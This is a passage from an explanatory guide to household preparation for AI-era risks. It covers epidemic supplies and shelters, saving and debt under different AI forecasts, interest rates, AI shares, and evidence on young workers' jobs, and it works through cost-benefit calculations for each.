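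Buying ahead also avoids the rush. After the Iberian blackout, demand on one Portuguese price-comparison site rose by 4,594 percent for radios and 1,728 percent for power banks, according to the city news site Lisboa Secreta.

### Whether AI makes epidemics more likely

Supplies for a power cut also help a family stay at home during an epidemic. AI could raise the risk of an epidemic by helping someone make or spread a dangerous disease, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

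In April 2025 the research organisation SecureBio published a test of practical virology problems on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several AI companies added safeguards to new models that year because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

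But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be chance. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The models of December 2026 are also far more capable than the ones used in the trial.

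In a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on SecureBio's test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, but SecureBio found that it already had. The experts also thought that strong safeguards on models and on companies that make synthetic DNA could bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent. They had almost no past cases to base these estimates on, and the fivefold rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is more informative than either figure.

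Natural epidemics are reason enough to prepare. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used four centuries of records to estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at about 2 percent. A household can base its preparations on that figure and treat any danger from AI as an addition to it.

### Respirators, filters, food and vaccines

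| Measure | Measured protection | Rough cost | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable respirator (FFP2 or N95) | Filters at least 94 or 95% of test particles; American safety rules assume a tenfold cut in what a fitted wearer inhales | £1 each | About five years |
| Reusable rubber respirator | Same tenfold cut for a half-face model, with a seal that is easier to get right | £25 to £40 | Many years, but filters need replacing |
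| Room air filter | Up to 65% less exposure in a laboratory room | Under $100 home-made | Months in use, years unopened |
| Several weeks' food | None measured; reduces contact with other people | About £35 per person per week | One to two years for tins and dry goods |
| Vaccination | 97% against measles after two doses; 40 to 60% against flu in a good year | Free to about £25 | One winter for flu, usually lifelong for measles |

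A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so that air passes through the material instead of around it. A beard or a gap beside the nose ruins the seal. The tenfold figure applies to workers who have passed a fit test, and an untrained wearer may get much less protection. Anyone buying respirators for an emergency should try several shapes and keep the one that fits.

How much a tenfold cut helps depends on how much virus is in the air. In a standard model, someone who breathes in an average of *d* infectious doses has an infection risk of

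1 − e^(−d)

The table shows what happens if a respirator cuts *d* to a tenth and a filter then removes a further 65 percent, the best laboratory result.

| Infectious doses without protection | No protection | Respirator | Respirator and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, such as a short shopping trip | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1, such as some hours in a crowded room | 63% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| 10, such as nursing a sick relative | Almost 100% | 63% | 30% |

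The examples are only illustrative, since the dose varies enormously between diseases and between patients. But they show why a respirator can be excellent protection in a shop and inadequate in a sickroom.

Masks have had less impressive results in everyday life than in the laboratory. In a 2021 Californian study, people who always wore an N95 or similar mask in indoor public places had 83 percent lower odds of testing positive for COVID-19 than people who wore none, though they may also have been more careful in other ways. A 2022 trial in four countries assigned health workers to wear either N95s or ordinary surgical masks while treating COVID patients. About 9 percent of the N95 group and 10 percent of the surgical mask group caught the disease, so the trial could not show that N95s were better. Many of those infected may have caught it at home or in the community, where they weren't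 wearing the masks.

Disposable respirators would be worth buying even if they gave only modest protection. Eighty of them, or twenty each for a family of four, cost about £80, which is £16 a year over five years. If the chance of a severe pandemic is 2 percent a year, they must be worth £800 to the family in a pandemic to justify the cost, or £200 a person. American agencies value a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of death at $90, so the respirators would need to lower each person's risk of dying by only about 3 in 100,000. For many adults, the risk of dying from COVID-19 during a year without vaccines was tens of times larger than that. Respirators are also useful for wildfire smoke and for sanding floors.

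Air filters require less effort from the people they protect. Fortune (2022) describes a teenager in Ontario, Shiven Taneja, who built Corsi-Rosenthal boxes for elderly and immunocompromised people for less than $100 each. Each box is a household fan taped to four or five furnace filters. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, found that a box produces roughly 1,000 to 1,400 cubic metres of clean air an hour, enough to filter the air in a 50-cubic-metre living room at least twenty times. The parts are standard in North America but hard to find in Britain, where a small commercial purifier costs about £100 and usually cleans less air.

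The 65 percent figure comes from American government researchers, who released artificial breath particles in a conference room with two commercial purifiers. Adding masks for everyone raised the reduction to 90 percent. There is less evidence that filters prevent illness. In a 2024 trial in Australian care homes, residents had fewer respiratory infections with working filters in their rooms than with fake ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. A filter also does little to protect someone sitting face to face with an infected guest. Its everyday benefits are easier to establish, because it also removes smoke and pollen.

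Vaccination comes first for diseases that already have a vaccine, because it works all day without anyone having to remember it. A family can check this week that its routine vaccinations are complete. But a vaccine for a new disease takes time to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain gave its first dose outside a trial that December. In those eleven months, people could rely only on masks, cleaner air and distance.

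### From three days to a month

American politicians have been less keen on stockpiling than British ones. In November 2026, after a run of technical failures and cyber attacks in the United States, Vice President JD Vance said that friends had asked whether to build a bunker or stock up on food and water. *Outages spark demand for homes with bunkers* (Curran and Cameron, 2026) reports that he told them no, then added that people have to be "prepared for everything". In *Be prepared for everything* (Santucci and Yancey-Bragg, 2026), experts also saw no need for bunkers or months of supplies, but recommended a stash of essentials. Vance gave one answer for both bunkers and supplies, though their prices are very different. It is more useful to ask how much each further week of supplies helps.

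Storm Arwen, which hit Britain in November 2021, is a rough guide to how many days of supplies a home needs for a power cut. The energy regulator, Ofgem, found that more than a million homes lost power, nearly 40,000 for over three days and almost 4,000 for over a week. Three days' supplies would have been enough for about 96 percent of the homes affected, and a week's for more than 99 percent.

Suppose a storm cuts off a particular home once in twenty years, and 4 percent of these outages last more than three days. The chance of needing a fourth day's supplies is then 0.2 percent a year. Four more days of bottled water for a family of four would cost about £7 a year, so it would have to save the family £3,500 in a long outage to be worth buying. It probably wouldn't, because shops or relatives in the next town would still have water. On a remote farm, the odds of a long outage may be several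 times higher. Filling old bottles with tap water is free, so even a small benefit would justify it.

Storing three days' supplies is close to a no-regret action for many households. The case for a full week's supplies depends more on events missing from the storm record, such as a cyber attack that stopped pumps and payments nationwide. Families who think such an attack has even a 1 percent chance of happening each year have good reason to follow Sweden's advice instead of Britain's, because the extra supplies cost so little.

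Several weeks' food is mainly useful in an epidemic, when people need to avoid catching the disease from each other but the taps and cooker usually still work, so it can be ordinary pasta, rice and tins. A month's food for four, at £35 each a week, costs £560, but the family eventually eats most of it. The yearly cost is about £22 in lost interest and perhaps £28 in food that goes off. If the chance of a pandemic is 2 percent a year, spending this £50 is worthwhile if the food provides at least £2,500 of protection when one comes, equivalent to cutting each person's risk of death by about 9 in 100,000.

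Stored food could plausibly reduce the risk of infection for a household with an elderly member who can stay in. It is much less likely to do so for a nurse and a bus driver with children at school, since they will be exposed to the virus at work however much food they have. During COVID-19, some shelves were empty for a few weeks but food supplies continued, so two weeks' food would have given most of the benefit of four. A second month's food would help only if an epidemic were much more lethal or kept lorry drivers at home.

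The benefit of isolating at home also depends on how early a family starts. Vaniver argues in *Biodefense Shelters* that walls and distance are enough to keep out disease, because a virus, unlike an enemy, doesn't look for a way in. But infected people can spread some diseases before they feel ill, so a family that waits for someone nearby to start coughing may already have the virus in the house.

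### When a private shelter could be worth its price

The Independent lists shelters ranging from small tunnel-shaped ones at about $20,000 to flats in a converted Kansas missile silo at $3 million. Estate agents and bunker builders told Curran and Cameron that interest had surged in November 2026, though these sellers have a financial reason to say so.

One of the cheaper properties in their article is a $289,000 nuclear shelter in Silver Cliff, Colorado, with one bedroom and 35 acres. A buyer might get the money back by selling it later, so the main cost is the return the money could have earned elsewhere, which at 4 percent is $11,560 a year. To meet the standard of $90 for each 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of death, the shelter would have to lower the yearly risk by about 1 in 3,100 for each member of a family of four. That is nearly three times an average American's yearly risk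 of dying on the roads. The family probably lives and works hours away, which would make such a reduction harder to achieve.

There is a better argument for a shelter built specifically against disease. Ulrik Horn, who started a company to make such shelters, designed an inflatable plastic room that fits inside a garage or barn. Fans push filtered air into it, so any leak blows outwards. Horn's main fear is mirror life, which would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made any, but scientists worry that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, and that they could then spread through soil and air as well as from person to person.

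The filters would have to stop almost every microbe. Horn allows 160 cubic metres of air a day for four people, rounded up to 100,000 a year. If every cubic metre held 10 million microbes, as in the worst recorded dust storms, a trillion would reach the filters in a year. To keep the yearly chance of one getting through at 1 percent, the filters could let in no more than one microbe in 100 trillion.

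A single high-grade filter stops all but one particle in 2,000, so in theory five in a row would be enough. Tests at Los Alamos, an American nuclear laboratory, found that filters in series let through one particle in a trillion on average and one in 10 billion at worst. At the worst rate, about 100 microbes a year would enter Horn's shelter. Horn is fairly confident the design can do better, but acknowledges that nobody has tested it in real conditions. Removing up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything back in is another unsolved problem.

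In December 2024 Horn expected the shelter to sell for $39,000, including filters, water treatment and waste disposal. Solar power would add about $12,000, and a year's food would add $1,200 per person. The total for four people would be $55,800, excluding protective suits or equipment for going outside. At $9 million per life saved, the shelter would be worth buying if it lowered each person's chance of death by 0.155 percentage points, or about 1 in 645, over the shelter's lifetime.

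How likely the epidemic must be to justify the shelter then depends on how many people would die despite sensible precautions at home. The shelter's estimated benefit should include only the deaths it would prevent that respirators and a month's food would not.

| Chance of dying in the epidemic despite precautions at home | Break-even chance of such an epidemic during the shelter's lifetime |
|---|---|
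| 1% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 0.16% |

These figures assume the shelter works perfectly and everyone gets inside in time. If the chance of that were only 50%, the break-even probabilities would double.

The experts' estimate of 1.5 percent a year doesn't justify a shelter, because it covers any epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people worldwide, or roughly 1 person in 80,000. An epidemic that killed one in ten would be 8,000 times as deadly as that threshold, and its likelihood can't be inferred from their estimate. Over ten years the estimate comes to about 14 percent, well above the figures in the lower two rows, but using it there would repeat the mistake of the buyer who accepts one probability for every size of disaster.

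The shelter's price looks most reasonable in the bottom row, but its benefit there is also the hardest to believe in. If microbes killed everyone outdoors, the family would have a year's food and no obvious way to live afterwards. Horn says that people could not just wait inside for the danger to pass, that shelters would only give time for a wider rescue, and that most effort should go into preventing such a disaster. A family could defend the purchase if it already has the cheap supplies, can afford to lose $56,000 and puts the chance of such an epidemic, followed by a successful rescue, above 1 in 645, but few families meet all of those conditions.

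## Saving, debt and investment

People who are seriously worried about AI give opposite advice about what families should do with their savings.

### Why people who fear AI disagree about saving

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. In an October 2026 interview he said that he doesn't save for retirement. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Soares puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 50 percent, though he thinks people can still prevent it. *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (TechSpot, 2026) quotes him as saying that he hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, for a decade, so his decision is older than the headlines suggested.

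John-Clark Levin also favours spending more now, and the risk of death is only one of his reasons. He expects AGI within a decade and thinks the result will be either very good or very bad. If it is good, he expects people to be so much richer in 2040 that a dollar saved today will add little to their lives. He therefore tells families to take the trip to Italy now. He doesn't recommend running up credit card debt, and he accepts that savings give people flexibility in the near term. His advice is aimed at people in their twenties and thirties who are saving as if they will retire in a world much like that of 2026.

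Benjamin Todd gives nearly the opposite advice. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), he recommends building up large savings because wages may collapse once AI can do most work. He again advised saving more in a later Future of Life Institute podcast, *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks catastrophe is very likely if AGI comes soon, but in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) he tells people to keep saving most of what they otherwise would. He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that people who aren't ready for one will find the prospect stressful long before it arrives. He recalls that Cold War nuclear strategists at RAND paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Jeff Kaufman writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he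 also still saves for retirement. He expects extremely capable AI to turn out either very well or very badly, so his own choices outside work matter most if AI changes the world less than he expects.

Some optimists also see no need to save. Elon Musk has predicted that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that nobody will need to save. The economist Allison Schrager replied in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement* that people save because they don't know what is coming, and that nobody, including Musk, knows now either.

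### How much to save if savings may prove useless

Soares, Levin and Musk all expect savings to stop being useful, though for different reasons. A simple model shows how much this expectation should change the amount someone saves.

Suppose a worker earns all her income in one period and lives on her savings in a second period of the same length. Her savings earn no interest, and she cares equally about both periods. Her well-being in each is the logarithm of what she spends, as in the earlier insurance example. With probability q, her savings prove useless because she is dead or because everything she wants is free. If she saves a share s of her income, she wants to maximise

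log(1 − s) + (1 − q) × log(s)

At the best s, moving another pound from the present to the future makes no difference to her. That happens when 1/(1 − s) = (1 − q)/s, which gives

s = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

| Chance that savings prove useless | Share of income saved | Compared with someone who sees no such chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 41% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% |

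The 50 percent in the top row comes from assuming that retirement lasts as long as work, so the last column is more useful. Someone who would normally save £300 a month would save about £247 if q were 30 percent and about £55 if q were 90 percent.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, an EA Forum post, suggests a simpler rule. People should estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. At a 30 percent chance of arrival, the rule gives £210 instead of £247. The post's early calculations also suggested that the rule was a little low. The post makes exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs soon and for those whose employers contribute generously to their savings.

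At 50 percent, the model recommends cutting saving by a third, which is a long way from stopping. But it assumes that the worker will have nothing else to live on. If she can also count on a later income worth a share f of what she earns now, such as a state pension, the best share to save becomes

s = (1 − q − f) / (2 − q)

She should save nothing if q is 50 percent and her pension is worth half her current income. If q is 90 percent, a pension worth a tenth of her income is enough. So saving nothing can make sense for someone who is very pessimistic or already has other resources.

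### Whether money becomes priceless or worthless

The model leaves out the possibility that savings might become enormously valuable. A reader called Eli, commenting on Levin's advice, argued that $1,000 invested today might be worth $1 million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. Eli suggested that how much someone owned when growth took off might even decide what share of the galaxy they controlled, but accepted that money might be worthless by then, because everyone was dead or society had found another way to distribute things.

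Levin replied that an average thousandfold return was unlikely once these possibilities were included. He expected cheap goods to leave people short of time instead of money, and governments to limit what the rich could buy. For small savers to end up owning galaxies, power would have to be concentrated enough to shut billions of people out for good, but not so concentrated that the richest could take the small savers' shares. He doubted that having $300,000 invested at that point instead of $100,000 would measurably change someone's share of the resources beyond the solar system.

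*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will keep its importance because machines and data centres will replace human labour. That could be a reason to own shares. But according to a note at the top of the essay, its main concern is that governments and companies will have less reason to care about people once they no longer need human labour. If so, a small saver's property might not be very secure.

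In the model, a thousandfold return doesn't change how much the worker should save. The logarithm of 1,000 × s is log(1,000) + log(s), and the first part is the same however much she saves. Higher returns make each pound she saves more valuable, but they also mean she needs to save fewer pounds, and with log utility the two effects cancel out. Someone who could still make good use of a second billion pounds should save more than the model suggests. Most people care more about living comfortably than about becoming extremely rich, so the chance that savings become worthless should affect their plans more than the chance of enormous returns.

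### How the risk of losing wages changes the answer

Todd's argument depends on a different probability. To include it, suppose the worker expects to earn as much in the second period as in the first, but there is a chance d that her wages disappear in a future where savings are still useful. She now maximises

log(1 − s) + (1 − q) × [(1 − d) × log(1 + s) + d × log(s)]

| Chance that savings prove useless | Wages certain to continue | 1 in 10 chance of losing them | 1 in 3 chance | Wages certain to stop |
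|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 12% | 25% | 41% |
| 50% | 0% | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 9% |

The last column repeats the earlier results. The zeros assume that she can't borrow against her future wages.

If the chance that savings will be useless stays the same, a greater risk of losing wages means more saving. Suppose the worker used to think she had a 1 in 10 chance of losing her wages and no chance that her savings would be useless, so she saved 20 percent. If AI raises the chance of losing her wages to 1 in 3 and the chance of useless savings to 30 percent, she should save 25 percent. If it instead raises the chance of useless savings to 50 percent, she should save 18 percent, close to the original 20. Fear of AI can therefore justify saving more, less or about the same, depending on how much each risk rises.

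The 1 in 3 figure is one rough guess, published in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, of the chance that wages will fall too low to live on within 20 years. The essay puts the chance within 100 years at roughly 2 in 3. Factories and AI systems can multiply, but land and energy are limited, and according to the essay those limits will probably hold wages down eventually.

In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd described another Epoch AI model in which wages rise tenfold even after full AGI and crash only years later. If 1 percent of tasks always needed a person, wages might never crash. A worker who was sure of the tenfold rise should save little now and much more later. But average pay could rise tenfold while a particular translator's pay fell to nothing, and she would then need whatever she had already saved.

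### Emergency money, workplace pensions and card debt

An emergency fund is worth having for ordinary reasons, though the last few thousand pounds are harder to justify than the first. Suppose a savings account pays 3 percentage points less than shares return on average, so each £1,000 in the fund costs £30 a year. If a family needed that £1,000 in an emergency and didn't have it, borrowing it on a credit card at 24 percent for a year would cost £240. Holding the £1,000 therefore breaks even if the chance of needing it is 30/240, or 12.5 percent, a year.

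Most families will need their first £1,000 more often than that, for a car repair or a broken boiler. They might need a sixth £1,000 only if someone was out of work for months, perhaps once in fifteen years. But by then the card might have reached its limit, and the family might have to miss the rent, which would cost far more than £240. A higher risk of losing a job to AI strengthens the case for holding the later thousands. Shares are a poor substitute for cash because their prices often fall in the same recessions that put people out of work.

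Families with card debt should keep only a small savings fund until they have cleared the debt. Holding £1,000 in savings at 4 percent while owing £1,000 at 24 percent costs £200 a year.

Some people who expect AI to end the world wonder why they should repay their debts at all. If someone borrows at an interest rate r and values spending equally this year and next, the loan pays off only if the yearly chance of never having to repay it is above

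r / (1 + r)

Borrowing on a credit card at 24 percent breaks even only if the chance of the world ending is about 19 percent a year. Soares's forecast of 50 percent over ten years works out to only about 7 percent a year, so card debt is a bad deal even if he is right. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who intends to repay a loan if the world is still here in 2033 has to start preparing now, so the loan doesn't give them much more to spend.

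Workplace pensions are hard to beat if the employer contributes. Under the legal minimum in Britain, a typical worker who gives up £80 of take-home pay gets £100 in the pension after tax relief, and the employer adds £60. This doubles the worker's money before any investment growth or tax on withdrawals. In expected money terms, contributing is worthwhile unless the chance that the pension proves useless is above 50 percent. Contributions beyond the amount the employer matches are harder to justify, because tax relief is the only immediate gain.

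### What interest rates suggest about AI

Borrowers choosing between fixed and variable rates need some idea of what AI might do to interest rates, but economists disagree even about the direction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of transformative AI should push real interest rates up whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be rich or dead soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

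Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth brings. A future with more of what people already buy is a reason to save less, but people might save more to afford something new and expensive, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds competition between households for wealth. In this model, AI takes over all human labour on the day it arrives, and the pay for that work goes to households in proportion to their wealth. Each household saves more to get a larger share, but because they all do, no household's share grows. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. The model assumes that productivity grows by 30 percent a year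 after AI arrives, and that everyone shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely.

A newer model by the same economist, Caleb Maresca, gives the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though economic growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. AI may move wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to be poorer, so they want more bonds, which pushes rates down.

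The best evidence from markets fits the newer model better, though it has other explanations. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around the dates of 30 AI model releases by leading companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the returns investors get on the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner, and didn't change significantly around the other 13.

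If Chow and colleagues' theory is right, falling yields mean that investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. In the simplest version, each release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It seems odd for good news about AI to do either, especially 30 times in a row. Andrews and Farboodi also consider Maresca's explanation and two others. Rich households might save most of their gains from AI and put some of the money in bonds, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They can't tell which explanation is right. Thirty events is also a small sample, and the result fails one of their two main statistical tests over the longer of their two time windows.

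None of this research measures how much families themselves save. The effect on a borrower is also small, since 0.1 percentage points of interest on a £200,000 mortgage is £200 a year.

### Fixed-rate borrowing

Todd suggests long-term debt at a fixed rate, and Mowshowitz advises against borrowing but makes an exception for mortgages. If AI pushes rates from 5 to 10 percent, the yearly interest on £200,000 doubles to £20,000, but a borrower with a fixed rate keeps paying £10,000. At 5 percent, the loan also passes the repayment test described earlier if the yearly chance of never repaying is above 4.8 percent, so it is slightly favourable on Soares's forecast.

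This protection depends on where the borrower lives. Americans can often fix a mortgage for 30 years, which leaves them with a below-market rate if rates rise, and they can refinance to get most of the benefit if rates fall. In Britain most fixed rates last between two and five years, and borrowers usually pay a charge to leave early. A British borrower who fixes for five years in 2027 may have to accept the market rate in 2032, perhaps just as AI begins to change it.

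The main danger of a mortgage is losing the income that pays for it. Todd's reason for saving is that wages may disappear, so a family that wants to borrow for longer should also have a larger emergency fund. Buying a house also gives a family land, which may stay scarce when AI has made other things cheap, but Mowshowitz points out that a house ties up money and makes it harder to move.

### Index funds and AI shares

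A broad index fund holds shares in hundreds or thousands of companies in proportion to their market value, so its investors already own part of the large listed AI companies. Nobody knows which companies will profit most from AI, and some of the leaders may not be publicly traded. *How to hopefully make money off AGI* (2025), a personal blog post, argues that index funds may still capture much of the value, for example when a listed company buys a successful private one.

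Buying AI shares separately could work as insurance for someone whose job is at risk. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. Andrew Chen, an economist at America's Federal Reserve Board, outlined the paper, and an AI system wrote most of it. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent, but a typical household's consumption falls by 25 percent because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent.

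On those figures, dividends from AI shares grow to 3.2 times their old level and dividends from other shares to 1.2 times. If share prices rose in proportion, a translator with £10,000 in AI shares would have £32,000 after the leap, compared with £15,000 if the same money were in an index fund.

The protection is expensive because other investors want it too. In the model, if the yearly chance of such a leap is 1 percent, investors pay roughly twice as much for each pound of dividends from an AI company as from any other company. The shares are also useless if humans go extinct, so the protection is worth less when extinction is more likely.

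To replace two years' wages of £30,000 after the leap, the translator would need about £19,000 in AI shares. If the AI boom collapsed and the shares fell by 80 percent, she would lose about £15,000. Holding £1,000 would be much safer but would replace only about five weeks' pay. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002 and took until 2015 to recover, even though the internet did transform the economy.

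AI shares also suit some workers much better than others. A software engineer at an AI company may lose her job and her savings in the same crash, so she has more reason to avoid them than the translator does. Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds that buying shares in a company short of funds may help it build dangerous AI faster. He makes an exception for most of the largest technology companies, because they have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can spend.

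### Regret in the four futures

The table gives the likely regret from taking each step, compared with spending the money or, for the mortgage, choosing a variable rate.

| Step | Gradual change | Survivable disruption | Rapid transformation | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency fund | Small | None if the family needs it | Small | The spending it gave up |
| Matched pension | None for most people | Moderate if the family needs cash it can't reach | Moderate if abundance or new taxes make it useless | The spending it gave up |
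| Clearing card debt | None | Small if the family keeps some cash | Small | The money it repaid |
| Long fixed-rate mortgage | Small if rates fall | Small | None if rates rise, moderate if they fall | Almost none |
| Broad index fund | Small, except after a long slump | Large if the family has to sell after a crash | Small if ownership still counts | The spending it gave up |
| Concentrated AI shares | Large if the boom ends | Large if the family has to sell | None if it chose the right companies, large if not | The spending it gave up |

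In the last column, a pessimist can lose only a limited amount by saving. Someone who puts away £200 a month and dies in a catastrophe after ten years has missed out on £24,000 worth of meals, holidays and gifts. That is a real loss, but someone who saves nothing and then lives to 90 in a fairly normal world may regret it for more than twenty years.

Clearing card debt is a no-regret action for almost everyone, and so is saving the first thousand pounds of an emergency fund. Contributing to a matched pension comes close. Once a family has enough cash, an index fund is a low-regret choice for money it won't need for many years. Buying AI shares is low-regret only if the holding is small.

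### How country, age and income change the advice

Access to pension money matters more to people with short timelines, and the rules vary widely between countries. Mowshowitz notes that an American can empty a retirement account early for a 10 percent penalty plus income tax. Suppose a worker taxed at 22 percent contributes $1,000 and her employer matches it in full. If she leaves the job once the match is hers to keep and withdraws the whole $2,000, she keeps $1,360, compared with $780 if she had taken the $1,000 as pay. A comment under *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, another EA Forum post, lists several ways to avoid the penalty.

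In Britain, withdrawing money from a private pension before the minimum age usually means a 55 percent tax charge, and that age will rise from 55 to 57 in April 2028. A 30-year-old therefore can't normally use her pension until 2053, three years after the experts' median date for AI that beats top professionals. It makes sense for her to contribute enough to get the full employer match and keep the rest of her savings in an account she can access before then.

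State support also affects how much people need to save. The full British state pension is about £12,500 a year, which is half of a £25,000 income and an eighth of a £100,000 income. If people on these incomes see a 50 percent chance that their savings will prove useless, and trust the state pension to continue, then under the model the lower earner should save nothing more and the higher earner should save 25 percent. Savings can also reduce benefits. A British family with more than £16,000 in accessible savings can't claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, but money in a pension doesn't count until they reach state pension age.

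Countries without large AI companies may find it harder to tax the gains from AI and share them out. A global index fund gives a family in such a country a small stake in those companies, however much tax its government collects.

Younger people have more reason to doubt that they will ever need a pension, but they also have more time to make up missed savings if they change their minds. Suppose a 30-year-old stops saving £300 a month for five years, and savings grow by 4 percent a year after inflation. At 67 she will have about £68,000 less in today's money. She would have to save an extra £91 a month from 35 until she retires to make that up. A 60-year-old who did the same would have only two years to catch up, and neither of them could recover the employer contributions they had missed.

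## Choosing work and training

A 30-year-old who earns £30,000 a year and works until 67 will earn about £1.1 million before tax, far more than most people save, so her choice of job or course can matter more than anything she does with a pension. So far, AI seems to have harmed people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. Economists disagree about how large the effect is and whether AI caused it.

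### The evidence that young workers are losing ground

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle speed up. Software development ranks high and cleaning ranks low.

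Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in other occupations grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers show no such gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by 6 percent.

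The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left jobs exposed to AI fell. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which would explain why the losses have fallen on new graduates rather than their managers.

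Slow hiring also hurts older people who lose a job. Kaymak (2026) found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people take longer to find new work, not because they lose jobs faster. If a jobseeker's chance of finding work fell from 25 to 20 percent a month, the average search would take five months instead of four. Anyone unhappy in an exposed job therefore has good reason to find another before resigning.

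### Why other studies find little effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching did not change the result. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared surveys of chatbot use with official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours, according to the review *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

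These studies partly disagree because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a warehouse instead lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. In ADP's data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2 percent. The Danish research compares people who use chatbots with people who don't, so it would miss a slowdown in hiring that affected both groups.

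The samples also differ. Fairlie and Wu used a household survey that covers few people of any one age and occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect. ADP's data come mostly from larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in ADP's data, but by only 2 points in a large government survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. A student who hopes to work in a bank therefore has more reason to worry about the payroll evidence than one who hopes to teach.

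Even where the decline is clear, AI may not be the main cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how many graduates each occupation employs, the estimated decline falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. But this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect if AI is best at what degrees teach. Young workers in exposed jobs also gained ground during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen 30 points since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed the earlier gain.

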